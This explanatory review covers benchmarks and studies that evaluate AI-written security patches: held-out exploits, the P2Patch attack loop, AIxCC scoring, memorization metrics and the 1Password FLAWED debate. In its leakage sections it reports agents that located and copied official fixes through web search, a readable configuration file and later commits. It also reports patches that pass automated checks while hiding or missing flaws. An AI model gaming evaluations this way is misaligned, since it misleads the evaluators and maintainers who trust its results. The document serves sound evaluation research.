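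Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected the fixes for 3,094 CVEs in open-source projects and searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same CVE or the first fix. They found follow-up changes for 440 CVEs, excluding fixes that developers had completed within a day. They read 50 of these and judged the first fix incomplete in 26, which implies that about 7% of all security fixes were incomplete. With a sample of 50, the true figure could easily be from 5% to 9%. Developers typically took half a year to complete the fix.

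The 7% is probably too low, because it leaves out gaps that nobody had noticed and follow-ups that didn't mention the first fix. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) found 641 incomplete fixes among 25,113 CVEs, less than 3%. But it counted only patches linked from the US national vulnerability database, and Li and Paxson point out that the database may not list follow-up fixes.

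One of these 641 cases was in XFS, a Linux file system. The developers fixed an overflow by rejecting any count above a maximum, but the program stored the count as a type that could be negative, so some very large values became negative and passed the check. Eighteen days later, a second patch changed the type to one that could not be negative. Stone describes a similar mistake in the first fix for an iOS flaw that attackers exploited again in 2022. That fix checked a size against an upper limit but not a lower one.

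Another example is PyYAML, a Python library that could run code hidden in the data it loaded. NVD's *CVE-2020-14343 Detail* attributes this flaw to an incomplete fix for an earlier one, CVE-2020-1747. According to PyYAML's *Fix for CVE-2020-14343*, the developers then moved a few of the functions that build objects from the "full" loader to the "unsafe" one. Wang and colleagues cite this case, along with incomplete fixes in Pillow and Django, as a reason to judge AI patches by real exploits. However, an incomplete fix can still stop the one exploit that their benchmark reruns.

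In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced 26 faulty fixes in the Linux kernel to three common causes. Some developers relied on the symptoms of the crash and misunderstood its cause. Others understood the cause but overlooked similar code elsewhere, as in one fix that corrected several file systems but missed tmpfs. The rest made a new mistake while writing the fix. AI agents that patch the place where a program crashes are making the first of these mistakes.

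### Attacking the patched program

A benchmark can reduce this problem by using several exploits for each flaw. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers programs built around language models, counts a patch as successful only if it passes every security test for the flaw. PatchBench generates its variants by fuzzing, which suits flaws that crash the program.

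P2Patch, a repair system that Iranmanesh and colleagues published in October 2026, has an AI agent attack each new patch. The agent can look for weaknesses in that patch, including flaws that cause no crash, like the one in plexus-utils.

The system uses two agents, an exploiter that writes exploits and a patcher that edits the program. Both receive the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, which gives its type and the suspected route from hostile input to dangerous operation. They don't receive the CVE number, the official fix or any published exploit, and they can't search the web. A run goes as follows:

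1. The exploiter writes an exploit, and the system runs it on the vulnerable program. If three attempts fail, the run ends without a patch.
2. The patcher edits the program to stop the exploit. If its first patch fails, it can make up to two corrections.
3. The exploiter sees the patch and tries to write a different exploit for the same flaw that works on the patched program.
4. If the new exploit works, it becomes a permanent requirement. The patcher must now stop both this exploit and the original one.
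5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the exploiter fails to find another bypass or has had four rounds.
6. The system reruns all the exploits from earlier rounds and rejects the patch if any of them works again. It also checks that the patch hasn't broken anything that worked before.

Two human reviewers then read the patch without knowing which model or version of the system wrote it. They reject it if, for example, it removes security checks or changes functions unnecessarily.

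In the customer lookup, the exact-match rule would pass step 2 but fail step 3 as soon as the exploiter changed a character. The apostrophe rule would pass every round and the final check in step 6, so only the reviewers could object that it rejects Ms O'Brien's name.

### Two suites of held-out exploits

The patcher has worked to stop every exploit it saw during a run, so Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote more exploits by hand and used them only for grading. They divided these held-out exploits into two suites according to whether the official fix stops them:

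| Suite | On the vulnerable program | On the officially fixed program | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix-closed | works | blocked | 324 exploits for 101 flaws |
| Residual | works | works | 66 exploits for 40 flaws |

For each flaw, a patch's coverage of a suite is

$$C = \frac{B}{B+R}$$

where $B$ is the number of exploits that the patch blocks and $R$ is the number that still work. Inconclusive runs count towards neither. If a suite has five exploits and the patch blocks three, fails to block one and gives an inconclusive result for the last, its coverage is 75%. The researchers average coverage over all the flaws and count a flaw as zero if the system produced no acceptable patch for it.

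The official fix would score 100% on the fix-closed suite and 0% on the residual suite, because exploits were assigned to the suites according to whether that fix stopped them. So these scores can't show whether AI patches are better or worse overall than the developers' fixes. But the residual suite can show whether a patch stops attacks that the official fix missed, which most other checks can't. For example, a patch could pass a test suite based on the official plexus-utils fix without stopping the neighbouring-folder attack, because the 2016 fix didn't stop it.

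Iranmanesh and colleagues checked the residual exploits against the projects' later history and could determine what had happened to 23 gaps. Developers had since closed 14 of them, a median of just over two years after the official fix. The other nine were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects. An open gap isn't always dangerous, since an attacker may have no way to reach the code.

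Official fixes for 40 of the 101 flaws left at least one of these attacks working. This share is far higher than Li and Paxson's 7%, probably mainly because Iranmanesh and colleagues searched for gaps, while Li and Paxson counted only those that developers had already found and repaired. The 101 flaws also aren't a random sample, and path traversal, the type of flaw in plexus-utils, is especially common among them.

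### Results on 101 flaws

The flaws came from 60 CVEs in Java projects and 41 cases in C and C++ projects. In the main experiment, both agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the exploiter found a working bypass after the patch had stopped the first exploit. A system that ended at step 2 would have accepted all 41 patches.

The exploiter's success rate didn't fall in later rounds. It found a bypass in 41% of the runs that reached the first round of attack, 37% of those that reached the second, 53% of those that reached the third and 50% of those that reached the fourth. The patches may still have improved, because only runs with a successful bypass went on to another round. The later rounds therefore contained the flaws that were hardest to patch, and the last had only eight runs.

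Iranmanesh and colleagues also ran two simpler versions of the system to find out what each part contributed. In one, an agent patched the program from the description alone. In the other, the patch also had to stop one working exploit, but the patched program faced no further attacks.

| Version | Fix-closed coverage | Residual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Description and one exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
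| Full system with repeated attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Adding one exploit produced no statistically detectable gain. It raised fix-closed coverage for ten flaws and lowered it for three, and a difference this large would arise about 29% of the time if the exploit had no effect. Adding the repeated attacks then raised fix-closed coverage for another ten flaws and lowered it for none. If the attacks had no effect, ten changes would all go in the same direction once in 512 times. The attacks also raised residual coverage for seven flaws and lowered it for none.

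The exploit may still have helped the patcher somewhat. Two of the three losses came from runs that scored zero because they produced no acceptable patch, although the simplest version had full coverage for both flaws. In one of these runs, the exploiter never produced a working exploit. A practical system could then fall back on an ordinary patch.

The third loss was in Hutool, a Java library, where the exploit led the patcher to repair only one route to the flaw. That patch stopped one of the five fix-closed exploits, while the patch written from the description alone stopped four.

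The full system and the simplest version had the same fix-closed coverage for 81 of the 101 flaws, often because the simplest version's patch already stopped every exploit in the suite. For plexus-utils, even the patch written from the description alone stopped the attack that the developers had missed in 2016, perhaps because the correct way to write the check is now well known.

The full system cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for the simplest version, and most of the benefit came from the first two rounds of attack. Iranmanesh and colleagues didn't test the simplest version with the same budget. For $2.09, it could have made four attempts at each flaw or spent longer looking for other routes, so it's unclear whether repeated attacks are the best use of the extra money.

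### Other models and repair tools

The researchers repeated the experiment with three other models, each acting as both exploiter and patcher:

| Model | Flaws with an accepted patch | Runs with a bypass | Fix-closed coverage | Residual coverage | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 100 | 47% | 92.1% | 79.5% | $2.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 41% | 84.7% | 62.5% | $2.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 35% | 82.1% | 60.8% | $0.54 |
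| GPT-5.6-luna | 66 | 31% | 59.4% | 40.0% | $0.16 |

GLM 5.2 had the most bypassed patches during its runs but the best patches at the end. A high bypass rate can come from a weak patcher or a strong exploiter, and this experiment can't separate the two because the same model wrote and attacked the patches. Having one model attack another's patches would help separate them. GPT-5.6-luna's coverage was low mostly because of missing patches, since the reviewers rejected 26 of the patches it completed. Its accepted patches had an average fix-closed coverage of 90.9%.

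The held-out exploits can also grade patches by other tools. Iranmanesh and colleagues ran three published repair tools on Claude Haiku 4.5 and compared them with P2Patch on the C and C++ flaws that each tool could attempt:

| Tool | Flaws compared | Tool's fix-closed coverage | P2Patch's fix-closed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| San2Patch | 33 | 60.8% | 92.2% |
| LoopRepair | 39 | 32.5% | 93.0% |
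| PatchAgent | 16 | 83.6% | 92.9% |

LoopRepair checks each patch by rerunning a single input that crashed the program. Of 29 patches that passed this check, only 10 stopped every exploit that the reference fix stops, and 13 stopped none of them.

Only part of P2Patch's lead over these tools comes from attacking its own patches. Its simplest version, which patched from the description alone, scored 85.7% on the full set of 41 C and C++ flaws. The LoopRepair comparison covers 39 of those flaws, so most of the gap between LoopRepair and P2Patch must have other causes. One may be Claude Code, the general coding agent that all versions of P2Patch run on. The tools also started from different information. San2Patch, for instance, worked from a crashing input.

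### When the exploiter finds nothing

The 41% bypass rate is an upper bound on how often the exploiter found a substantially different attack. The system runs each new exploit to confirm that it works and rejects exact repeats, but it doesn't measure how much a new exploit differs from earlier ones. Some bypasses may therefore be the same attack in a slightly different form. A patch that fails against a rewritten version of the same attack is still bad, so this limitation matters less for judging the patch.

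More than 41% of the patches may be bypassable, since the model that attacked them was small and had a limited number of attempts. Stronger models might write better patches but also find more ways around them, so the rate for current leading models could be higher or lower.

Testing with held-out exploits revealed attacks that the exploiter had missed. Of the 98 patches that P2Patch finally accepted, 22 failed to stop at least one attack that the official fix stops. In Hutool, the exploiter found no bypass, although four of the five exploits that the official fix stops still worked. In four other runs, the exploiter was still finding bypasses when it reached the four-round limit.

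Even full coverage of both suites doesn't prove that a patch is complete, because the people who wrote the held-out exploits could not think of every attack. Some suites contain only one exploit. The developers of plexus-utils could have written several exploits in 2016 and still missed an attack that uses a neighbouring folder with a similar name.

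## Does it matter whether the AI system has seen the exploit or the official fix?

Iranmanesh and colleagues reserved some exploits for grading because of what they call the oracle-reuse problem. Repair systems often use the same evidence to guide a patch and to decide whether it worked. An agent that has the original exploit can keep editing until the exploit fails, so its patch will nearly always pass the final rerun, whether or not the patch is sound.

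The earlier example of 200 patches shows how much this weakens the evidence. In that example, a pass raised the probability that the flaw was closed from 50% to 77%, because all 100 good patches stopped the exploit but only 30 of the 100 bad ones did. If the agent could rerun the exploit as it worked, and 95 of the 100 bad patches stopped it, a pass would raise the probability only to 51% (100/195), no more than the old test suite did. Having the exploit may also help the agent write more good patches, which would put the starting probability above 50%. But the rerun can't show whether that happened, because nearly all the bad patches pass it too.

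Hiding the exploit from the agent would make the rerun useful again, but it would also make the task less realistic. A developer who receives a report of a flaw normally gets an exploit with it and has good reason to use it.

The exploit isn't always ready to use, though. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce 150 CVEs from 327 public exploit reports. Exploits consisting of code worked without extra effort 51% of the time, while those requiring someone to interact with the program did so only 12% of the time. Le and colleagues had to write exploits for 37 of their 62 Go flaws because none was available.

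It is reasonable to test agents both with and without access to the exploit. In either case, the grade should also depend on something the agent hasn't seen, such as a held-out exploit or the maintainers' test.

### What the agent is told

Le and colleagues ran two experiments that varied what the agent received. Both experiments used the same flaws and the same agent, OpenCode running Claude Sonnet 4.0. In the first, the researchers either included the project's build and test scripts in the prompt or left the agent to work out how to build and test the project. In the second, they always provided these scripts and varied whether the agent also received the exploit.

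| Flaws | What the agent received besides the bug description | Exploit stopped | Maintainers' test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in C/C++ | nothing | 18 (72%) | 7 (28%) |
| 25 in C/C++ | build and test scripts | 23 (92%) | 9 (36%) |
| 25 in C/C++ | scripts and exploit | 23 (92%) | 9 (36%) |
| 62 in Go | nothing | 45 (72.6%) | 25 (40.3%) |
| 62 in Go | build and test scripts | 43 (69.4%) | 26 (41.9%) |
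| 62 in Go | scripts and exploit | 59 (95.2%) | 30 (48.4%) |

Seeing the exploit helped the agent stop it in 16 more of the Go cases, but only four more patches passed the maintainers' test. Among patches that stopped the exploit, the share that failed the maintainers' test rose from 40% to about 49%. Anyone who graded only by the exploit would have reported a large improvement and missed that stopping the exploit had become a less reliable sign of a good patch. Similarly, Iranmanesh and colleagues found that supplying one exploit brought no detectable gain against held-out exploits.

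The build scripts seemed to help in C and C++, where projects have many different build systems. They made little difference in Go or Rust. In Rust, the agent stopped 21 exploits with the scripts and 20 without them. Go and Rust projects mostly build with their language's standard commands, which the agent could guess.

Each condition had only one run, so chance may explain some of the differences. The gain of 16 patches is too large for chance to explain, but the gain of five in C and C++ could be luck. Even if the scripts turned five failures into successes and no successes into failures, five changes would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time.

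Le and colleagues attribute the different effects of seeing the exploit to its form. A Go exploit is a short program that shows which function to call and with what values, while most of the C and C++ exploits are files of opaque data. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of form. The agent had already stopped 23 of the 25 C and C++ exploits without seeing them, which left little room for improvement. The descriptions of those flaws also included a sanitizer report showing where the program crashed. A better test would give some agents the exploit for a C flaw as a data file and give others an exploit for the same flaw as a readable program.

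### How the official fix leaks

An agent that finds the official fix can copy it. Le and colleagues identified three ways Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, did this.

In the first case, the agent used web search to fix a flaw in xz, a Go package for compressed data. The flaw let an attacker make a function read input without limit. After reading the description, the agent made four web requests, the last of which fetched the official fix. Its patch cited that page and passed both the exploit check and the maintainers' test. Web access was on by default. Turning off the search tool isn't enough to prevent this, because an agent that can run shell commands can use them to download the page.

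Another agent learned the location of the official fix from a configuration file. The researchers had put the build scripts and exploit for a PHP flaw in the same folder as the official fix and the maintainers' test, and an early version of their setup let the agent read the whole folder. The agent listed the folder, opened the configuration file, and made edits identical to the official ones.

In the remaining case, the description of a flaw in bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, mentioned that an old problem had returned. The agent searched for that problem in the project's git history, the record of its past changes. It found a commit with the change it needed and copied that change almost line for line.

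Le and colleagues count this as a leak, although they admit that a developer would have done the same. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses a more helpful standard. It treats reading commits from before the flawed version as ordinary debugging, even if the old code resembles the official fix, but counts reading later commits as a leak because a developer facing the flaw could not have seen them. The bluemonday agent described its source as "the fix pattern used before", so by this standard it probably did nothing wrong.

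Later commits left in a repository can raise models' scores. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found such commits in the public containers of SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of general programming tasks, and estimate that they raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9 percentage points. Le and colleagues found in their survey that SEC-bench, ARVO, ExtractFix, Vul4C and VJBench all left the full history in place. To avoid the problem in their own dataset, they replace the history with a single commit that contains the flawed version.

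Stronger tests don't catch an agent that copies the official fix, because the copy passes the maintainers' test and stops every exploit that the official fix stops. The only remedies are to prevent the agent from accessing the fix and to read the record of its actions.

The setup can also make a good agent look bad, as it did when conflicting test files caused the correct patch for Fiber to fail. Le and colleagues also noticed runs that took far too long. Claude Code used a second model to check whether each shell command was safe, but their network settings didn't connect to that model, so each command was delayed by about two minutes. On a large project, these delays could make an agent run out of time and appear unable to repair the flaw.

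### Remembered or worked out?

Closing these routes doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Most benchmark flaws are old and public, and their official fixes are in repositories that AI companies probably used as training data. Shen and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how closely AI patches resembled the developers' own. Their measure, DiffBLEU, is a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1:

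$$\begin{aligned}\text{DiffBLEU} = {} & 0.3\,\text{BLEU}(\Delta_r,\Delta_c) + 0.3\,\text{BLEU}_w(\Delta_r,\Delta_c) \\ & + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}(C_r,C_c) + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}(C_r,C_c)\end{aligned}$$

Here $\Delta_r$ is the developers' patch, $\Delta_c$ is the AI system's patch, and $C_r$ and $C_c$ are the relevant code around each. BLEU is the text measure described earlier, and $\text{BLEU}_w$ is a version that gives the programming language's keywords more weight. $\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}$ and $\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$ apply CodeBLEU's comparisons of syntax and data movement to the surrounding code. The measure ignores comments, treats all literal values alike, and keeps added lines separate from removed ones.

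Shen and colleagues flag a patch as memorized if it scores above 0.75. The two text scores contribute at most 0.6 and the two context scores at most 0.4, so a patch has to resemble the official one in both text and context. In one flagged patch for the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same check in the same place as the developers did, but with a different comment and error message.

They ran three models on the 300 flaws in SEC-bench, once as agents and once without access to the repository. In the second setting, each model received only the code that the developers had changed and a little context, and couldn't run anything.

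| Model | Flagged without repository access | Flagged as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents see more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix. But agents could also compile the program and rerun the exploit, so they may instead have found the right repair more often. If a flaw has one natural repair, every competent programmer's patch will resemble the official one.

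The threshold can't show whether a patch came from memory. To set it, three researchers judged whether patches by another model, Kimi K2.6, were substantially similar to the official ones. On a second set of 100 flaws, they judged every patch that scored above 0.75 to be similar, and only 1.1% of those that scored below it. This shows that DiffBLEU measures similarity well, but the reviewers couldn't tell which patches came from memory. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace any patch to training data.

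Garg and Degiovanni gave 14 models a vulnerable function from a Java encryption library, and all 14 made the same two changes as the developers. They switched to an encryption mode that detects tampering and required a 128-bit authentication tag. The models may have remembered the fix, but it is also standard advice, so the match doesn't show whether they had seen it.

Low similarity to the official fix is no better as evidence that a model didn't remember it. *AgenticRepair* (2026) reports that none of 298 patches for SEC-bench flaws exactly matched the official fix. On average, about 12% of the lines in either patch appeared in both, and the paper concludes that its agent writes new repairs. But changing one variable name is enough to make two lines count as different, and a low average can hide a minority of near copies. A model can also remember the idea of a fix and write different code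 to implement it.

### Does memory raise scores?

Remembering a fix doesn't inflate a model's score if the model could have worked it out anyway. The more important question is how much worse models do when they can't have seen the fix.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated this for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 ordinary Python bugs. They first tested whether a model could complete rare snippets from a project, which would suggest that the project was in its training data. Then they checked whether the official fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training data ended. If both were true, they excluded the bug and recalculated the model's score.

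This lowered the success rates of 2023 models by 42.5%. By 2025 the reduction was 5.2%, and the leading system fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. The effect remained larger for harder bugs. Each of the top ten systems lost at least a fifth of its score on bugs that would take a developer one to four hours to fix, although only 21 to 25 such bugs were left. The remaining bugs may also be harder for other reasons, since the projects later removed or rewrote the fixes for most of them.

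These are not security flaws, but the result suggests that memorization matters less for recent models than the 25% figure might imply. Le and colleagues add that a model reciting official fixes would pass the maintainers' tests, which many patches fail. The failing patches were therefore not recited, though the passing ones may have been.

Shen and colleagues move and alter the flaws in PatchBench to prevent recitation. To move a flaw, they reverse the official fix and search the project's history for the newest version in which the reversal brings the flaw back. They then rename variables, rewrite loops, reorder code and sometimes move part of a function into a new one. With these changes, DiffBLEU flagged 0% to 1.4% of patches.

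That drop doesn't prove that the similar patches in SEC-bench came from memory, because PatchBench contains only flaws whose fix lies away from the crash, and agents often patch such flaws in the wrong place. About 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed different code from the reference patch. Moving a flaw also doesn't stop a model from using a remembered idea. In mruby, a model that recalled that the compiler should pack arguments at 13 could still do so if every variable had a new name. Running the same agents on the same flaws before and after the move would show how much the move affects their scores.

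### Real flaws and artificial ones

Garg and Degiovanni compared 15 real Java flaws with 41 artificial versions of them. Earlier researchers had made the artificial versions by having a language model alter the officially fixed code until the original attack worked again. In one real flaw, a web library didn't check addresses for `..`, which could lead to a restricted folder. The official fix checks the finished address, while the artificial version applies the same check to a parameter's name, where it does nothing.

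The 14 models, all now old, each received one function and had one attempt. At least one model repaired 8 of the 15 real flaws (53%), but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). Garg and Degiovanni conclude that the models struggle to generalize beyond flaws they have seen before.

The difference in repair rates is mostly due to how the artificial flaws were distributed. Of the 41 artificial flaws, 23 are versions of just three real ones, and no model repaired any of those three or their artificial versions. One of the three also required a newer version of a library, which the models couldn't install by rewriting a function. If we exclude these three and their artificial versions, the models repaired 8 of 12 real flaws (67%) and 10 of 18 artificial ones (56%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

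Artificial flaws of this kind are also a poor test of memory, because a model that remembered the official fix could use it to repair both the artificial version and the real one. A broken check may simply be harder to notice than a missing one.

### What a score should disclose

The same model stopped 69% or 95% of the same Go exploits depending on whether it had seen them, so a score means little without a description of the test conditions. Le and colleagues recommend publishing the full prompt, the agent's tools and network access, the source of the code and what the researchers removed from it, the checks used to judge success, and the reasons for each failure. They also recommend reporting results with and without any exploit or build script the benchmark supplies.

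Their list should also include whether the agent had seen the evidence used to grade it, and in what form. None of the 13 benchmarks they surveyed documents the form in which exploits are presented. Researchers should report how many times they ran each task, because a small improvement in a single run could be luck. They should also give the date of each official fix and the end date of the model's training data, so readers can compare scores on flaws whose fixes the model could have seen in training with scores on flaws fixed later.

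## What happens when AI patches are judged in competitions and in practice?

A competition has to set such conditions in advance, because entrants build their systems to earn points. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, AI systems competed to find and patch flaws in open-source software. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The scored tasks came from 24 C and Java projects and contained 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of these flaws, modelling them on old ones, so that the systems couldn't just recall the fixes.

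### How DARPA scored a patch

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide* (2025), an exploit was worth up to two points and a patch up to six. A patch earned nothing unless it met four conditions:

- It applied to the project, and the project still built.
- It stopped every known exploit for at least one flaw.
- The patched program passed all the functional tests.
- It followed the rules, which banned patches that merely hid a flaw.

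To apply the exploit condition, the organisers pooled exploits from all seven teams and the task writers, then worked out which ones triggered the same flaw. Teams couldn't see one another's exploits, so many of these were in effect held out. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), a post by Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, explains that this gave teams a reason to repair the root cause instead of filtering out one input.

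The condition was stricter for flaws where the teams happened to find more exploits. In an example from DARPA's guide, one flaw has five exploits from four sources, while another has a single exploit from one team. If that team also patches the second flaw, its patch only has to stop the team's own exploit.

The ban on hiding flaws covers bad patches that can still pass the exploit and the tests. In DARPA's example, a program frees the same memory twice. Deleting every instruction that frees memory would stop the crash and might pass the tests, but the program would use more and more memory as it ran. DARPA also banned tricks that prevent the sanitizer from detecting an error, such as moving the faulty code into a separate process. Recognising such patches takes human judgement, and the organisers reserved the right to audit submissions.

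Speed and accuracy affected the score too. A patch's value fell steadily from six points at the start of a task to three at the deadline. DARPA then multiplied a team's total for the task by

$$1-(1-r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 25% lost 32%. Spending an eighth of the available time on extra checks also cost 6% of a patch's value, so a team that was fairly confident in a patch had little reason to keep testing it.

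A patch that stopped none of the flaws hurt a team's score more than one that damaged the program and failed the functional tests, which earned no points but didn't lower $r$. DARPA reasoned that developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test, and that some systems might not be able to run the tests themselves.

The company Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the accuracy rule's deductions, but only 31.7% of its patches were accurate, so it finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to some systems breaking down, so the ranking is a poor guide to which team's system wrote the best patches. One task needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the systems.

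According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together found 54 of 70 known flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. Elsewhere, DARPA says the teams found 86%, which matches 54 of the 63 flaws that Zhang and colleagues count. With 63 as the total, the teams patched 68%.

### Wrong patches that passed every automatic check

Zhang and colleagues also examined whether patches that passed all the automatic checks correctly repaired the program. Among the finalists with the most accurate submissions, 16% to 21% of these patches were semantically wrong, meaning that the patched program didn't behave as it would after a correct repair.

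The researchers also ran Claude Code, which hadn't competed, on the same 63 flaws. It produced 53 patches that passed the checks, and 20 of them (38%) were wrong. Another patching agent, MultiRetrieval, did worse, with 26 wrong patches out of 57 (46%).

*ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's own account of the final, reports a similar result. The team's system submitted patches for 42 flaws after the patches had passed its internal tests, and the organisers awarded points for 31 after inspecting them by hand. The other 11 (26%) may include patches that failed against another team's exploit, so the 26% isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

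Newer agents make fewer of these mistakes. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that by early 2026 the best agents correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the earlier study. About 80% of the best agents' passing patches were correct, up from 62%. The weakest agent repaired about 36 flaws, and roughly 60% of its passing patches were correct. Some of the improvement could come from memorisation, since the organisers have been publishing the challenges.

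In the competition, about one in five of the best agents' passing patches was wrong. On PatchBench, the comparable figure for Codex was about one in three, probably in part because every flaw there has to be fixed somewhere other than where the program crashes. The competition's flaws are more varied, so one in five is the better estimate for a maintainer who handles a mix of reports. But the competition's planted flaws may be easier to repair than those developers introduce by accident.

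### 1Password's six complex flaws

In August 2026, Mierczuk and colleagues reported much lower success rates in the 1Password study of "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects" (FLAWED). They chose six flaws whose official fixes had to change several files, functions or routes through the code. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging system Apache ActiveMQ, the programming library Spring AI, and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI.

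Codex with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the patches. Each agent worked in three ways: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of a validator, or exploring freely. The researchers also wrote nine prompts for each flaw, which varied in style, completeness and accuracy. With 20 attempts at every combination, each model made 540 patches per flaw, for a total of 6,480.

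In 400 attempts, the agent appeared to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) excludes these and gives the following results for the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and made no erroneous change in behaviour | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed behaviour | 20.1% |
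| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Only the patches in the first row count as successes. Patches in the middle row changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input or altering how it reads expressions. Most of those in the last row left at least one route of attack open, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* puts the share that did so at 49.3% of the total.

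More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile because they blocked the path to the dangerous code without removing it. In Spring AI, a user's text could reach a component that evaluates expressions, which let an attacker run commands. Both models often neutralised certain characters, as the apostrophe rule does in the customer lookup, instead of replacing the component with a restricted one. If the fragile patches were not counted as successes, the success rate would be about 17%, according to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*.

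These percentages are less precise than the large number of patches suggests. The patches were repeated attempts at only six flaws, and the success rate varied considerably between flaws, so six other complex flaws could give a very different average. CyberScoop also noted that the study left out newer models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Grading by the same models

The two models that wrote the patches also graded them. Each patch received one grade from the model that wrote it, starting fresh, and one from the other model. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades.

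Davi Ottenheimer's hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) collects evidence from the paper itself that these grades were unreliable. They agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the official fix as correct, but the Linux fix contained an error that the kernel developers corrected in their next change. Of 783 patches for that flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders detected it in only 24. For Chrome, around 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of them.

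Ottenheimer concludes that the report is false and that 1Password knew it. But both errors made the patches look better than they were. If the graders counted all 224 faulty Linux patches they missed as successes, correcting this would lower the success rate from 26.0% to 22.3%. The graders may also have rejected good patches for differing from the official fix, and the agreement figure doesn't show how often that happened.

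Ottenheimer's objection that the study has no human baseline is stronger. The kernel developers' first fix was faulty, so a programmer given the same six flaws would not have scored 100% either. Mierczuk and colleagues didn't measure how far above 26% a programmer would score.

### The Trail of Bits review

In September 2026, Trail of Bits published Naik's review, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's summary, Naik found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings, not the highest available. Excluding cases in which the agent seemed to have used the official fix, Naik also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied for the flaw. Naik warns that this figure greatly overstates how many flaws were repaired.

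Trail of Bits and 1Password both have an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes its work in an OpenAI programme that finds and repairs flaws in open-source projects, and Mierczuk and colleagues use two patches from that programme as a case study of bad AI patching. 1Password used the paper by Mierczuk and colleagues to introduce a new research team. Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the paper's three authors, like Hussain, had previously worked at Trail of Bits. Hussain also criticises their claim that there was very little earlier research, since they don't cite obvious predecessors such as Meta's AutoPatchBench.

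The gap between 26% and 86% comes mostly from the different criteria. Both figures describe patches from the same experiment, so misleading prompts and low reasoning settings would have reduced both. While working, some agents could also run a script that reproduced the flaw, which would have helped them block the supplied exploit.

Naik's 3,067 patches are only about half of the 6,080, and Wheeler doesn't explain how Naik selected them, so part of the gap could come from the selection. The graders found about 1,581 successful patches in the full set. Even if all of these were among the 2,634 that blocked the exploit, the other 1,053 or so (about 40%) failed the stricter standard. If successes were equally common in both halves of the set, about 70% of the patches that blocked the exploit failed it. Grading errors could change either figure, but only very large errors would make blocking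 the exploit a good substitute for the stricter standard.

The experimental conditions are more useful for judging how well agents could do with competent instructions. 1Password reports that correct information raised the success rate to 31%, and incorrect information about the cause or the right fix lowered it to 15%. By those figures, misleading prompts account for only a small part of the failures.

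However, Ottenheimer cites 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance, from the version of the paper before 1Password's October update. The higher figure may count something different, such as success with one kind of prompt or fixes that also changed behaviour. If it measures the same thing, the prompts had a much larger effect than 1Password's current post implies.

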